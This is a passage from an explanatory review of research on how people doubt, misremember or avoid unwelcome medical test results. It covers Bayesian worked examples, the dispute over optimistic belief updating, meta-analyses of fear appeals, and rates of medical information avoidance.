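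Waiting times don't easily distinguish these accounts, because both allow a student to take longer over bad news. The accounts differ more clearly when the evidence varies in quality. Someone who is only looking for reasons to reject bad news should, if she can find any objection, reject strong evidence about as readily as weak evidence. But someone who thinks harder about bad news should notice when the evidence is strong. Ditto's view therefore implies that people will be more sensitive to the quality of evidence when it is unwelcome than when it is welcome.

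In one 1998 experiment by Ditto and colleagues, participants read another student's assessment of them. The researchers had either let the writer say anything or told the writer to be only positive or only negative. An assessment written under such instructions is poor evidence of what the writer thinks. Participants took this into account when the assessment was critical, but when it was flattering, they tended to conclude that the writer liked them either way. Participants distracted by a second task didn't take the instructions into account even when the assessment was critical, which suggests that noticing the weakness of the evidence took some thought.

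The researchers found the same pattern with medical results. They told participants that something other than the deficiency could have caused their test result, and that this was either fairly likely or very unlikely. Participants with an unfavourable result trusted it less when the alternative explanation was likely. Those with a favourable result paid little attention to how likely the alternative was.

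A woman might get a result from a cheap home test and then from a good laboratory. If the news is bad, she should doubt the home test and trust the laboratory more. If it is good, she may find both equally convincing. A researcher who gave people only home test results would find that those with bad news were more sceptical, and might call them biased even though they were the ones paying attention to the test's quality.

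This fits the suspicion that some of the gap between coffee drinkers and abstainers in the caffeine experiments came from abstainers believing the article too easily. It fits less well with the results of B. R. Sherman and Kunda, whose threatened readers could tell a study's stronger features from its weaker ones only about as well as other readers could. The task may explain the difference. Sherman and Kunda asked everyone for a detailed evaluation of the study's methods, so even readers who liked the result had to think about its quality, whereas nobody ordinarily asks healthy patients to evaluate a good test result.

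Thinking harder about evidence does not guarantee a fair judgment either, because a person may distinguish good evidence from bad and still hold both to too high a standard. The 1998 experiments show that people who receive bad news respond to differences in the quality of evidence, but not that they believe the news as much as the evidence warrants. Ditto describes belief as a compromise between what people want to believe and what they are able to believe. He told Holtcamp that people will believe unwelcome things if the information is clear enough.

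The view also applies only to people who keep thinking about the bad news. Ditto says that people first respond to a health scare by turning towards it and trying to "think it away", whereas the sexually active students who watched the HIV film seem to have let their minds wander. A test result may be harder to ignore than a film because it is short and personal, and soon requires a decision. The TAA experiments also gave people something to do about the threat straight away, if only to dip a strip of paper again.

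### Remembering real results

People can make a bad test result less threatening by remembering it as better than it was. Croyle, Loftus and colleagues (2006), in *How well do people recall risk factor test results?*, tested the cholesterol of 496 adults, gave them counselling, and interviewed them one, three or six months later. Only 38% remembered their exact level, but 89% remembered their risk category. The people with the worst results were the most likely to remember both their level and their category as healthier than they were.

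Some people would remember their high cholesterol as lower than it was even if nobody minded having high cholesterol. A woman whose level was 290 may remember only that it was "rather high" and guess 260, because levels around 260 are more common. Anyone in the highest category who misremembers their category can only remember a lower one. To show that people misremember their results because they want better ones, researchers would have to compare these errors with those of people who had very good results. If people just tend to remember their levels as closer to average, those with very good results should remember theirs as worse than they were, by about as much.

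The study is better at ruling out some other explanations. People who had improved their diet might have reported what they thought their cholesterol was now instead of their test result, but Croyle and colleagues found that the bias in people's memories was unrelated to their reported efforts to lower their cholesterol. It was also unrelated to their age, education or knowledge.

Cragun, Sears and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Associated With Inaccurate Recall of Inherited Cancer Genetic Test Results*, surveyed 807 people with an inherited gene variant that raises the risk of cancer, on average about four years after they were first tested. Guidelines recommend a change in medical care for people with any of these variants. The researchers compared people's answers with their medical records and found that 91 people (11%) had the result wrong or did not remember taking a test.

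If people protect themselves by forgetting bad news, their errors should mostly be reassuring. Some people did make reassuring errors: 22 did not remember the test, nine thought that their variant was of uncertain significance, and two thought that they had tested negative. But another 22 knew that they had a harmful variant and could not name the gene, and 18 named the wrong gene, which seems unlikely to comfort anyone. Only two of the 807 people remembered the bad result as a good one, so this kind of error seems to be rare, at least in this group.

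People who were less distressed by their result, or who had more positive feelings about it, were more likely to misremember it. Forgetting may have protected them from distress, or the result may have made less of an impression because it never upset them, which is closer to Cragun and colleagues' explanation. The researchers measured feelings and memory in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first.

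The researchers also found evidence against the idea that people forget the most threatening results. The high-risk breast cancer genes include BRCA1 and BRCA2, and guidelines for carriers include the option of removing both breasts. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, carriers of these genes had less than a fifth of the odds of misremembering their result compared with carriers of genes not mainly linked to breast cancer. Publicity may explain this, since many people have heard of BRCA and few of RAD51C. Knowledge seems to matter in general, because people who knew more about hereditary cancer also remembered their results better.

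The sample probably leaves out many of the people most likely to deny a result. Almost all participants came from a research registry for inherited cancer, and someone who thinks her test was wrong has little reason to join one. About three quarters had a college degree, and people without one made more mistakes. All the participants had a harmful variant, so we can't tell whether people with good results would have forgotten fewer details.

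How well patients remember a test result is an imperfect guide to whether they believe it. A patient can remember the name of the gene, the date of the test and everything the counsellor said, and still think the laboratory mixed up the samples.

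## Whether the doubt is motivated or reasonable

A patient who gets a bad test result may be reasonable to suspect that the laboratory mixed up her samples. Laboratories sometimes mix up samples, and if she feels well and has never had a worrying result before, a mix-up may be the more likely explanation. She would have had much less reason to suspect one if the laboratory had told her that she was healthy. Most healthy people have good reason to find bad medical news more surprising than good news, and it makes sense to check surprising news more carefully. The students in the enzyme experiments might therefore have responded just as they did even if they had not cared about their health at all.

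Kunda herself raised this objection in 1990, about other tests as well as medical ones. She thought people who believe they are intelligent are justified in doubting an intelligence test they have failed.

Kunda's main reply was that a single motivational process can explain a wide range of findings, whereas her critics needed a new assumption about prior beliefs for each one, often without evidence. This argument is less persuasive for medical tests, because the critics need only assume that students expect to be healthy, and Kunda cited evidence that they do. She also pointed to experiments in which people agreed to argue for something they did not believe. Their views tended to shift towards it afterwards, but not if they had taken a tranquilliser. Prior beliefs alone do not easily explain the tranquilliser's effect, but these people were justifying their own behaviour rather than judging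 a diagnosis.

### How much doubt a bad result deserves

Suppose that 5% of women like our patient have a certain disease. A test correctly identifies 90% of the women who have it (the test's sensitivity) and 90% of those who don't (its specificity). If she tests positive, her chance of having the disease is

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.90}{0.05\times 0.90+0.95\times 0.10}\approx 32\%.$$

If she tests negative, her chance of being healthy is over 99%, whereas a positive result from the same test is probably wrong. If half of the women like her had the disease, either result would have a 90% chance of being right, and she should find them equally convincing.

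Her rating of the test itself can also reasonably depend on the result if she is unsure how good the test is. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the test is 90% accurate and that it is useless, giving a positive result half the time regardless of who takes it. With a 5% prior, an accurate test would come back positive only 14% of the time. A positive result is therefore evidence that the test is useless, and the chance that it is accurate falls from 50% to

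$$\frac{0.14}{0.14+0.50}\approx 22\%.$$

After a negative result, the chance that the test is accurate rises to 63%. Students in the enzyme experiments were in a similar position, since they had just heard of the test, which was a strip of paper.

People's prior beliefs seem to affect how they rate evidence even when they have little reason to want a particular answer. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes an experiment in which Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two made-up issues and then showed them studies of high or low quality. Participants rated studies that agreed with their new beliefs more favourably, especially if the beliefs were strong.

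But surprise can't justify ignoring a bad result completely. The woman in the second example now thinks the test is probably useless, but her chance of having the disease has still risen from 5% to 11%. She would be making a mistake if she used her prior belief to dismiss the test and then felt surer that she was healthy because the evidence of disease was so poor. Lord, Ross and Lepper thought their participants had made a similar mistake about the death penalty. MacCoun reports that the three researchers objected less to people judging the studies in light of their existing beliefs than to people using those judgements to strengthen the same beliefs.

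### When a second test is worth having

Even if a good and a bad result are equally credible, it may be worth repeating only the bad one, because some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose again that half of the women like our patient have the disease, so that either result is 90% likely to be right. The treatment is a major operation, which would do 50 units of harm if she didn't need it. The disease grows slowly, so missing it until next year's check-up would do only 10. MacCoun gives a simple formula for how sure someone should be before acting. With $c_{FP}$ for the cost of a false positive and $c_{FN}$ for the cost of a false negative, it is

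$$p^*=\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}+c_{FP}}=\frac{50}{10+50}\approx 83\%.$$

After a positive result she is 90% sure that she has the disease, so she should have the operation. She then has a 10% chance of suffering 50 units of harm for nothing, an average of 5 units. If she takes the test again first and it comes back negative, the two results cancel out and her chance of having the disease returns to 50%, so she should decline the operation. Having this option reduces her average harm to 1.4 units, provided that the two tests don't tend to make the same mistakes. But if her first result is negative, a second test is no use to her, because even a positive result would only bring her back to 50%, which is too low to justify the operation.

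The students who dipped their saliva strips again after bad news might therefore have been behaving sensibly, even if the news had not surprised them. But if the disease were aggressive and the treatment mild, the patient should retest after a good result instead. MacCoun also points out that the consequences of error can justify treating evidence differently only when deciding what to do, not when judging how strong the evidence is.

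Extra checking also finds real mistakes. In 1977 Mahoney asked behaviour modification experts to review versions of a manuscript that had the same methods but different results. The experts judged the methods to be better when they liked the results. But those who received unwelcome results were more likely to spot an error that Mahoney had left in by accident.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, gave people a logic puzzle in which they chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Solving it requires looking for cards that could break the rule, which most people fail to do. People did far better when the rule implied that they themselves would die early. They had a strong motive to find a counterexample, but they had probably also expected to live a long time, so they may have looked for one because the rule surprised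 them.

### Separating expectations from wishes

Most people both hope and expect to be healthy, so to separate the effects of hope and expectation, researchers need to find people who expect bad news or lead them to expect it. In *Spontaneous Skepticism* (2003), a pair of experiments on medical diagnoses, Ditto and colleagues compared the effects of expectation and desirability and concluded that both contribute to people's scepticism.

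In *Biased Reasoning*, Renner (2004) analysed the answers of 590 people who had their cholesterol tested twice, six months apart, at a health screening in Berlin. Each time, they said what level they expected, took a finger-prick test, received their real result and rated how likely it was to be wrong or just a temporary fluctuation. About 70% had a raised level the first time, and more than two thirds of those had expected it.

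The table gives the average trust that people had in their first result, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good result | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Bad result | 5.9 | 5.2 |

People doubted a result noticeably more only when it was both bad and surprising. Those who expected bad news believed it about as readily as other people believed good news, and those who had expected a high level trusted a normal result.

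This pattern suggests that wishes and expectations work together, but expectations alone could still explain it. Renner asked people what level they expected, not how sure they were. Someone who says she expects a high level to avoid being disappointed may not be very surprised by a normal one, while someone confident of her health may be astonished by a high one. Renner also couldn't assign real cholesterol levels at random, so the people in the four groups may have differed in other ways.

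At the second screening, people could compare their new result with the old one. A repeated result deserves more trust than a contradictory one, and most people treated it that way. People with bad news rated the second result 5.8 on average if it agreed with their first and 4.9 if it did not. People with unexpected good news also trusted it less if it contradicted the first. When the two results agreed, people believed them whether they were good or bad, expected or not.

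Only people who expected good news the second time and got it trusted a result that contradicted the first one as much as one that matched it. A woman who has improved her diet has good reason to expect a better second result, but Renner found that people's trust in the result did not depend on whether they reported eating better. Renner concluded that people look more closely at any news that is bad or unexpected, and pay little attention to good news they expected.

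Renner also asked how threatened people felt. At both screenings, people found a high level less threatening if they hadn't expected it. At the second, this was true even though they thought unexpected results were as accurate as expected ones. This might be defensive, because people could more easily play down the danger than dispute a test result. But people who expected a high level may have had higher levels than those who didn't, and thus more reason to worry.

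About 70% of the people who had wrongly expected a good result the first time expected one again six months later. More than 40% of those surprised by their first bad result said they had changed their diet, so some may have expected a good result because of that change rather than out of denial.

Another approach is to give people a wish without changing the odds. Kunda describes a 1951 experiment in which Marks asked children whether they would draw a picture card from a pack. The children knew how many picture cards the pack contained, but more of them predicted a picture when it would win them a point than when it would lose them one. Their prior beliefs can't explain this, since the pack was the same in both cases. But a child who loses nothing by guessing wrong may name the card she hopes for. Kunda thought wishes might affect whether people interpret a 60% chance as "slightly likely"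 or "somewhat likely" without affecting the number. MacCoun mentions research by McGuire and McGuire that found only a weak tendency to think desirable things more likely.

### The dispute over good and bad news

Ratings of a test don't measure how much the result changed someone's mind. Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan measured this more directly in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011). Participants estimated their chance of experiencing each of 80 unpleasant events, such as an illness or a robbery. After each estimate, they saw the average chance for people like them, and they later estimated their own chance again. The researchers reported that participants changed their estimates more when the average was lower than they had expected than when it was higher. If so, people could learn from every statistic they read and still become too optimistic.

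Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that this difference was a statistical artefact, partly because the task can misclassify good news as bad. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, defend the original finding but illustrate this problem. Someone might think that the average person has a 40% chance of being robbed but put her own chance at 10%, perhaps because she rarely goes out at night. If she then learns that the average is 30%, the task classifies this as bad news because 30% is higher than her estimate for herself. But for her it is good news, because robbery is rarer than she thought.

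If she is right about how much safer she is than average, she should lower her estimate from 10% to about 7%. Her original odds of being robbed were 1 to 9 and the average person's were 2 to 3, so her odds were a sixth of the average. The new average of 30% gives odds of 3 to 7, and a sixth of that is 1 to 14, or a chance of about 7%. The task would record her lower estimate as a move in the wrong direction after bad news.

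Garrett and Sharot reply that such cases are uncommon. In two earlier studies, researchers also asked people to estimate the average, used that estimate to decide which news was good, and still found the asymmetry.

A second problem is that most serious misfortunes are rare. If the true average is 10%, a person can underestimate it by at most 10 points but overestimate it by far more, so people who get good news tend to have larger errors to correct. Garrett and Sharot simulated 1,000 experiments in which imaginary participants guessed at random and then moved their guesses a random distance towards the right answer. With the averages that Shah and colleagues had used, these participants looked optimistic about unpleasant events every time, although they had no preference about the outcome. The bias disappeared when Garrett and Sharot used averages centred on the middle of the scale. Both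 sides therefore agree that the task can produce a false bias, but they disagree about whether the original studies avoided it.

Pleasant events can help distinguish optimism from the artefact caused by rare events. Optimists should update more when they learn that a pleasant event is more likely than they thought, whereas the artefact makes people seem to update more when they learn that it is less likely. Shah and colleagues found the pattern the artefact predicts. Garrett and Sharot objected that Shah's team had made up the statistics for the pleasant events, some of which, such as attending a friend's birthday party, were nearly certain to happen. Garrett and Sharot instead asked 227 people which everyday events had happened to them in the past month, and used the answers to calculate the averages they gave another 142 people. The second group updated by 10.7 points after good news about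 unpleasant events and 6.6 after bad news. For pleasant events, the figures were 8.7 and 7.8. Both differences favour optimism, but the difference for pleasant events is small.

Researchers have also compared people's updates with what Bayes' rule would require. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, found that people updated about one point more after good news, when Bayes' rule required about one point more after bad news. They updated too little in both cases, by 3.5 points after good news and 5.5 after bad. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* also reports that people generally update too little. Much of what looks like resistance to bad news may therefore be a general reluctance to change one's mind. The larger shortfall after bad news is harder to explain this way, but the calculation depends on people reporting their own risk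 and the average risk accurately. Shah and colleagues found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments, and thought that no robust test of it existed yet.

If wishes cause the asymmetry, neutral events should not produce it. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) ran three preregistered studies with 300 people in total and found an asymmetry for neutral events. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret.

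Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, replied that the averages in these studies were again too low and that Burton and colleagues had left a fourth experiment, with 200 people, out of their combined results. When Garrett and Sharot included it, the asymmetry was no longer statistically significant in three of four supplementary analyses, though it only just missed the 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07). The remaining analysis still found a clear asymmetry.

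Garrett and Sharot then ran a new study with 100 people and better-balanced averages, and their main analysis found no asymmetry for neutral events. Three other methods did find one in the same data. Two indicated more updating when events were more likely than people had thought, and the third indicated more updating when they were less likely. This supports Garrett and Sharot's claim that people don't consistently update more in one direction, but also supports Burton and colleagues' complaint that the answer depends on the analysis.

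*Assessing the effect of negative mood states on valence-dependent belief updating* (Karnick, 2022) found that the asymmetry shrank when people were made to feel sad. It is not obvious why mood would affect the asymmetry if it were entirely an artefact. Sad people may care less about protecting a cheerful view of the future, but they may also start with gloomier estimates, which would change the size of the errors they had to correct. A more recent simulation, *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (2025), found that artificial agents designed to be optimistic updated more from good news. Optimism could therefore produce the asymmetry, but the simulation does not show that it does so in people.

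The effect may also depend on the topic. According to *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), Eil and Rao found it when people learned how intelligent or attractive they were. *Belief updating* reports no such effect in a financial task, where people's updates were on average close to what Bayes' rule requires. People presumably want money too, so wanting an outcome may not be enough to produce the effect.

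### Which findings survive the objection

In *What Does It Mean to Be Biased* (2014), Ulrike Hahn and Adam Harris, who also worked on the critiques of the updating task, asked what researchers should count as bias. A statistical estimate is biased if its errors lean in one direction on average. Psychologists often use the word more loosely, for instance to describe two groups disagreeing about the same evidence. Hahn and Harris argued that researchers who claim that reasoning is motivated need to compare it with how people ought to reason, and that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning looks weaker after this comparison.

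MacCoun describes a practical way to make this comparison by checking whether people use irrelevant information or ignore relevant information. By this standard, the students' lower ratings of the enzyme test are poor evidence of motivated reasoning, because a bad result is relevant to whether an unfamiliar test works, as the example above shows. MacCoun thought the students' other ratings counted against a rational explanation, because those who got bad news rated the deficiency as less serious and more common. But a healthy student who learns that she has a condition has some evidence that it is less serious and more common than she had assumed.

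The objection also weakens some of the evidence that people are too ready to believe good news. In the 1998 experiments by Ditto and colleagues, people with a favourable result cared little whether something else could have caused it. If a woman has a 5% chance of being ill, a good result from the 90% accurate test makes her 99% sure that she is healthy. If she then learns that the test was useless, she should still be 95% sure. After a bad result, the same discovery should lower her estimate of the chance that she is ill from 32% to 5%. She therefore has much more reason to care about the quality of the test when the news is bad.

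Kunda's comparison of serious and trivial versions of the same disease better distinguishes motivated from reasonable doubt, as does Liberman and Chaiken's matching of coffee drinkers with abstainers, though prior beliefs could still partly explain both results. Prior beliefs can hardly explain the results of Klein and Kunda's history trivia experiment, because it changed only what people wanted to be true.

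In the closest medical experiment, students seemed to doubt the enzyme test mainly when they had not heard that the deficiency was treatable. But they might have assumed that doctors have better tests for treatable diseases. If the finding is right, a doctor who can honestly tell a patient that her condition is treatable should do so early, because it may make the diagnosis easier to believe.

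## When frightening messages lead to action and when they lead to denial

Fear appeals are messages that try to frighten people into protecting themselves. Two theories of fear appeals predict that people act on these messages only if they are confident that the recommended action works (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). A doctor who tells a patient that her condition is treatable makes her more confident in the treatment. If the treatment is giving up cigarettes rather than taking a pill, she also needs to be confident that she can quit.

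### How threat and efficacy combine

In Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, published in 1975, people first appraise the threat by considering how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them (their susceptibility, or vulnerability). They then appraise the recommended action, including how well it would work (its response efficacy). In the original version, motivation depends on severity, likelihood and response efficacy multiplied together, so someone who thinks an action has no chance of working has no motivation to take it, however bad the disease. Rogers later added self-efficacy, which is people's confidence that they can carry out the action.

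This explains why a frightened person might do nothing, but not why she might start to doubt that she is in danger. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992) explains the doubt using the psychologist Howard Leventhal's distinction between controlling a danger and controlling the fear of it. A person who thinks the threat is trivial, or doesn't apply to her, ignores the message. If the threat seems serious, she becomes frightened and considers whether she can do anything about it. If she thinks she can, she controls the danger by changing her behaviour. Otherwise she controls the fear, for instance by denying the threat or avoiding the subject. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who don't feel able to stop texting at the wheel and persuade themselves that they can do it safely.

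### Two smokers and one warning

Suppose Ana and Ruth each smoke a pack a day, and their packs carry the same photograph of a diseased lung. Both believe lung cancer is terrible and that they may well get it if they keep smoking. Ana quit for eight months when she was pregnant. The photograph frightens her, but she remembers that she has quit before, and she makes an appointment at a stop-smoking clinic. By evening she is less afraid because she has started to do something about the danger.

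Ruth has tried to quit smoking four times and has never lasted beyond the weekend. The photograph frightens her just as much, but she doesn't think she can quit, so she looks for ways to feel less afraid. She thinks of an uncle who smoked until he was 90, and moves her cigarettes to a plain tin. Or she tells herself that she could get cancer whatever she does. Dillard and colleagues call this last reaction fatalism, one of the eight kinds of defensive reaction they list. It differs from denial because Ruth still accepts that she is at risk.

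According to Witte's model, a more gruesome photograph would make Ana more eager to quit and Ruth more defensive. A helpline number under the photograph might help Ruth, but only if she believes the helpline can get her past the first weekend. The model probably oversimplifies Ana's case. Dillard and colleagues point out that people also become defensive when a message conflicts with something they are committed to doing, so Ana, who also smokes, may become defensive too.

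Ruth may be right about her chances of quitting, and if she is, it isn't irrational for her to put off a fifth attempt. But those chances have no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer. Ruth and Ana had the same prior beliefs about smoking, so if the photograph makes Ruth but not Ana less sure that it causes cancer, it is hard to explain the difference by those beliefs.

### What the meta-analyses found

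Meta-analyses of fear appeals, which combine the results of many studies, usually report an effect size called d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If d is 0.29, the average person who received the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, concluded that strong fear appeals persuade people more than weak ones. Strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when paired with high-efficacy messages, and produced the most defensiveness when paired with low-efficacy ones. The finding about defensiveness supports Witte's model most directly, because the model also covers reactions other than following advice. But Witte and Allen combined different defensive reactions into one score, and Dillard and colleagues' surveys suggest that no single tendency underlies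 them.

De Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit (2007), in *The impact of vulnerability to and severity of a health risk*, tested whether telling people that an action works helps more when the message also makes the threat seem severe or likely. The extra benefit was only 0.09 to 0.14 and was not statistically significant.

In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) reanalysed the studies in earlier reviews using stricter criteria. They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour rather than intentions. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

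*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) covered 127 articles and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals worked with or without a statement about efficacy, but they worked better with one. The researchers found no type of message, recommended action or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of efficacy. Fear appeals had more effect on intentions and behaviour when they said the recommended action works, but not when they said people are able to do it. The overall effect was close to the 2015 figure, but this is limited confirmation because the researchers started from Tannenbaum and colleagues' list of studies and added only 15 comparisons.

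| Meta-analysis | Effect measured | d | Samples or comparisons |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Witte and Allen | Response-efficacy information on behaviour | 0.26 | 12 |
| Witte and Allen | Self-efficacy information on behaviour | 0.25 | 11 |
| Peters and colleagues | High rather than low efficacy on behaviour, under strong threat | 0.31 | 6 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Fear appeals on attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.29 | 248 |
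| Tannenbaum and colleagues | The same, with an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | The same, without one | 0.21 | 154 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Fear appeals on intentions and behaviour | 0.31 | 158 |

These results count against the older idea that too much fear is worse than a moderate amount. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers compared high with moderate fear, and the difference was close to zero (−0.05). Their data include Janis and Terwilliger's smoking experiment, but its effect of −0.72 is unusual.

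### Whether fear can backfire

Peters and Tannenbaum agree that fear works better on people who believe they can protect themselves, but they disagree about how it affects people who doubt they can. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that fear appeals work less well without efficacy statements but do not backfire.

Their data don't fully support the second conclusion. A message that doesn't mention efficacy can still reach people with plenty of it, like Ana, who already believes she can quit. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of readers are like Ana and the message moves them by 0.45 in the intended direction, while the other 40% are like Ruth and it moves them by 0.15 in the opposite direction. The average effect is 0.21, which is what Tannenbaum and colleagues found for messages without efficacy statements. A positive average is therefore compatible with a backfire effect in a large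 minority.

In about four fifths of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message. A smoker could sincerely say that day that she meant to quit and still be smoking a month later.

Peters and colleagues' criteria deal with both problems, but they leave only six studies. That is too few to show that threat has no effect when efficacy is low, and a few different experiments might have changed the result. Individual studies in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data had conflicting results. In a 2009 experiment with smokers by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, a stronger threat raised intentions by 0.81 when the message also had high efficacy, and had no effect (−0.01) when it did not. This is close to what the model predicts for Ana and Ruth. But in a 1987 study of exercise by Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux, threat had its largest effect (1.42) on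 women who read nothing about efficacy. And in a 1966 study by Leventhal and Watts, a more frightening message made smokers much less likely to have the chest X-ray it recommended (−1.57), even though it included an efficacy statement. An X-ray can find cancer but not prevent it, which may be one reason some people avoid testing.

Fear should be most likely to backfire when a message frightens people and then tells them that the recommended action doesn't work. Some experimenters wrote such messages, for instance warning readers that they could catch HIV even while using a condom. Bigsby and Albarracín analysed these separately from messages that didn't mention efficacy. Fear still had a positive average effect of 0.23 across 17 comparisons when the message said the action didn't work. For messages saying the action was difficult, the average was 0.09 across ten comparisons, indistinguishable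 from zero. There is therefore little sign that fear generally backfires on intentions or behaviour, though these averages could hide differences between readers.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of efficacy matters more. In *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues (2014) reviewed six meta-analyses and concluded that self-efficacy was especially important, whereas Bigsby and Albarracín found no benefit from self-efficacy information. Both could be right, because Bigsby and Albarracín classified messages by what they said rather than by what readers came to believe. One message in their data told people "It'll be easy, don't worry", which would not do much to make a reader more confident. They also cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues, in which interventions that raised both kinds of efficacy had an effect of 0.98 compared with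 interventions that raised neither. However, interventions that succeed in making people more confident may also be better in other ways. Only one experiment in Bigsby and Albarracín's data, by Wurtele and Maddux, varied the two kinds of efficacy independently.

Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, summarises an argument by Gerjo Kok, Peters and others that warnings on cigarette packets usually fail, because no convincing experiment shows that fear works without high self-efficacy, and smokers have little confidence that they can quit. Bigsby and Albarracín found a positive average effect for messages about smoking (0.27, from 29 comparisons), but this average mixes intentions with behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect for things people need to do only once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than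 for things they have to keep doing, such as exercising (0.21). However, images of disease have not reliably helped in vaccine trials.

### Doubting the threat but accepting the remedy

In Witte's model, Ruth denies the danger instead of acting on it. But Das, de Wit and Stroebe (2003) found in *Fear Appeals Motivate Acceptance of Action Recommendations* that people can do both. In their third experiment, 118 students in Utrecht filled in a questionnaire that supposedly measured their risk of stress-related illness. A computer told some of them, chosen at random, that their risk was high and others that it was low. They all then read about the effects of stress, followed by a letter recommending a stress management course.

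Students told they were at high risk rated the effects of stress as less severe than the other students did (5.1 compared with 5.7 on a 7-point scale). But they were also more willing to take the course (4.7 compared with 3.9), and more of them asked for information about it. A researcher who measured only the severity ratings might have concluded that the warning had failed.

Das and colleagues explain this with a stage model. A threatened person wants to be safe, so she first looks for reasons to think that the threat is exaggerated. She can't dismiss evidence without finding something wrong with it, as Kunda also argued, so some of the threat usually remains. She then wants the recommended action to work, so she looks for reasons to believe in it. De Hoog and colleagues go further and propose that defensive processing helps fear appeals to persuade people. *Processing of fear-arousing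 communications* reports two more experiments in which people showed both biases.

If this is right, frightened people may accept a useless remedy as readily as a good one. Das and colleagues gave some students weak arguments for the course and others strong ones. In the first two experiments, students who felt vulnerable to stress liked the course about equally whichever arguments they were given. They also listed more favourable thoughts about it than other students did, but no more unfavourable ones. In the second experiment, they had more favourable thoughts about the strong arguments than the weak ones, so they could still tell them apart. Das and colleagues also cite a 1990 study by Jepson and Chaiken, in which people with a lasting fear of cancer noticed fewer errors in a message recommending check-ups and agreed with it more.

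There is better evidence that vulnerable people accept the recommendation than that bias makes them accept it. Participants rated how useful and important the course was, and a course that may not work is still worth more to someone who is likely to become ill. Vulnerable people also did not consistently differ from others in their response to weak arguments. In the third experiment, the strength of the arguments made no difference to anyone's attitude.

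It is also unclear how far acceptance leads to action. In the second experiment, half of the students who felt vulnerable signed up for the course of five two-hour sessions, compared with 10% of the rest. But these students had judged their own vulnerability, and some may already have been struggling with stress. In the third experiment, where the computer assigned the risk, only nine of the 118 students signed up, and being told they were at high risk made no difference.

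### Where smokers' attention goes

A smoker has to keep paying attention to a warning before she can criticise it or accept its advice. In *Increased attention but more efficient disengagement*, Kessels and colleagues (2010) recorded electrical activity in the brains of smokers and non-smokers who saw more and less threatening health information. A target then appeared either on the same side as the information or on the opposite side, which required participants to shift their attention. The researchers measured the P300, a brain response that comes roughly 300 milliseconds after an event and tends to be larger when the event takes more attention.

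When the target appeared on the same side as the information, more threatening information produced a larger P300 in both groups, suggesting that it had caught their attention. When smokers had to shift their attention to the other side, their P300 was smaller after more threatening information than after less threatening information. Kessels and colleagues took this to mean that smokers found it easier to shift their attention away from the more threatening information.

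A defence this quick could explain why Blumberg's hidden camera recorded so little looking away during the HIV film. But participants' reaction times did not show the same pattern, so the conclusion depends on how one interprets the brain response. Smokers also see these warnings far more often than non-smokers, and may move on quickly because the warnings are familiar. If smokers move on quickly, for whatever reason, people like Ruth, who most need a helpline number, may not read one printed under a frightening photograph.

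## How often people decline medical information about themselves

People can avoid medical information about themselves by declining a test, putting it off, or never collecting the result. Smokers have less control over whether they see the photograph on a cigarette packet.

A woman who doesn't know the result of her HIV test is avoiding information only if she could have learned the result and chose not to. She may instead have forgotten the appointment, live a day's walk from the clinic, or be unable to afford the visit. *Information Avoidance*, a review of research in several fields, also distinguishes avoiding information from merely not looking for it. In *Health Information as "Fodder for Fears"*, Link interviewed 31 people and concluded that ignoring health information and avoiding it are different behaviours. Someone may throw away a leaflet because it looks dull, for example, rather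 than to protect herself from what it says.

Researchers often can't see why a person doesn't know something, so many of the rates they report probably mix avoidance with other obstacles.

### An average of about 30%

*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six US survey datasets, with 564,497 participants in 25 countries. Some studies asked people whether they avoided medical information or were likely to. Others counted people who stayed away from doctors, refused a test or didn't return for a result. The average rate of avoidance was 30% (95% confidence interval 27% to 34%).

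This figure is an average of the rates found in each study. One American study of HIV supplied about two thirds of all the participants, but Offer and colleagues' method gives studies fairly similar weights when their results differ as much as these did. The rates also varied between diseases.

| Disease | Avoided or likely to avoid information | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13–36% |
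| Cancer | 29% | 23–35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25–39% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26–55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2–81% |

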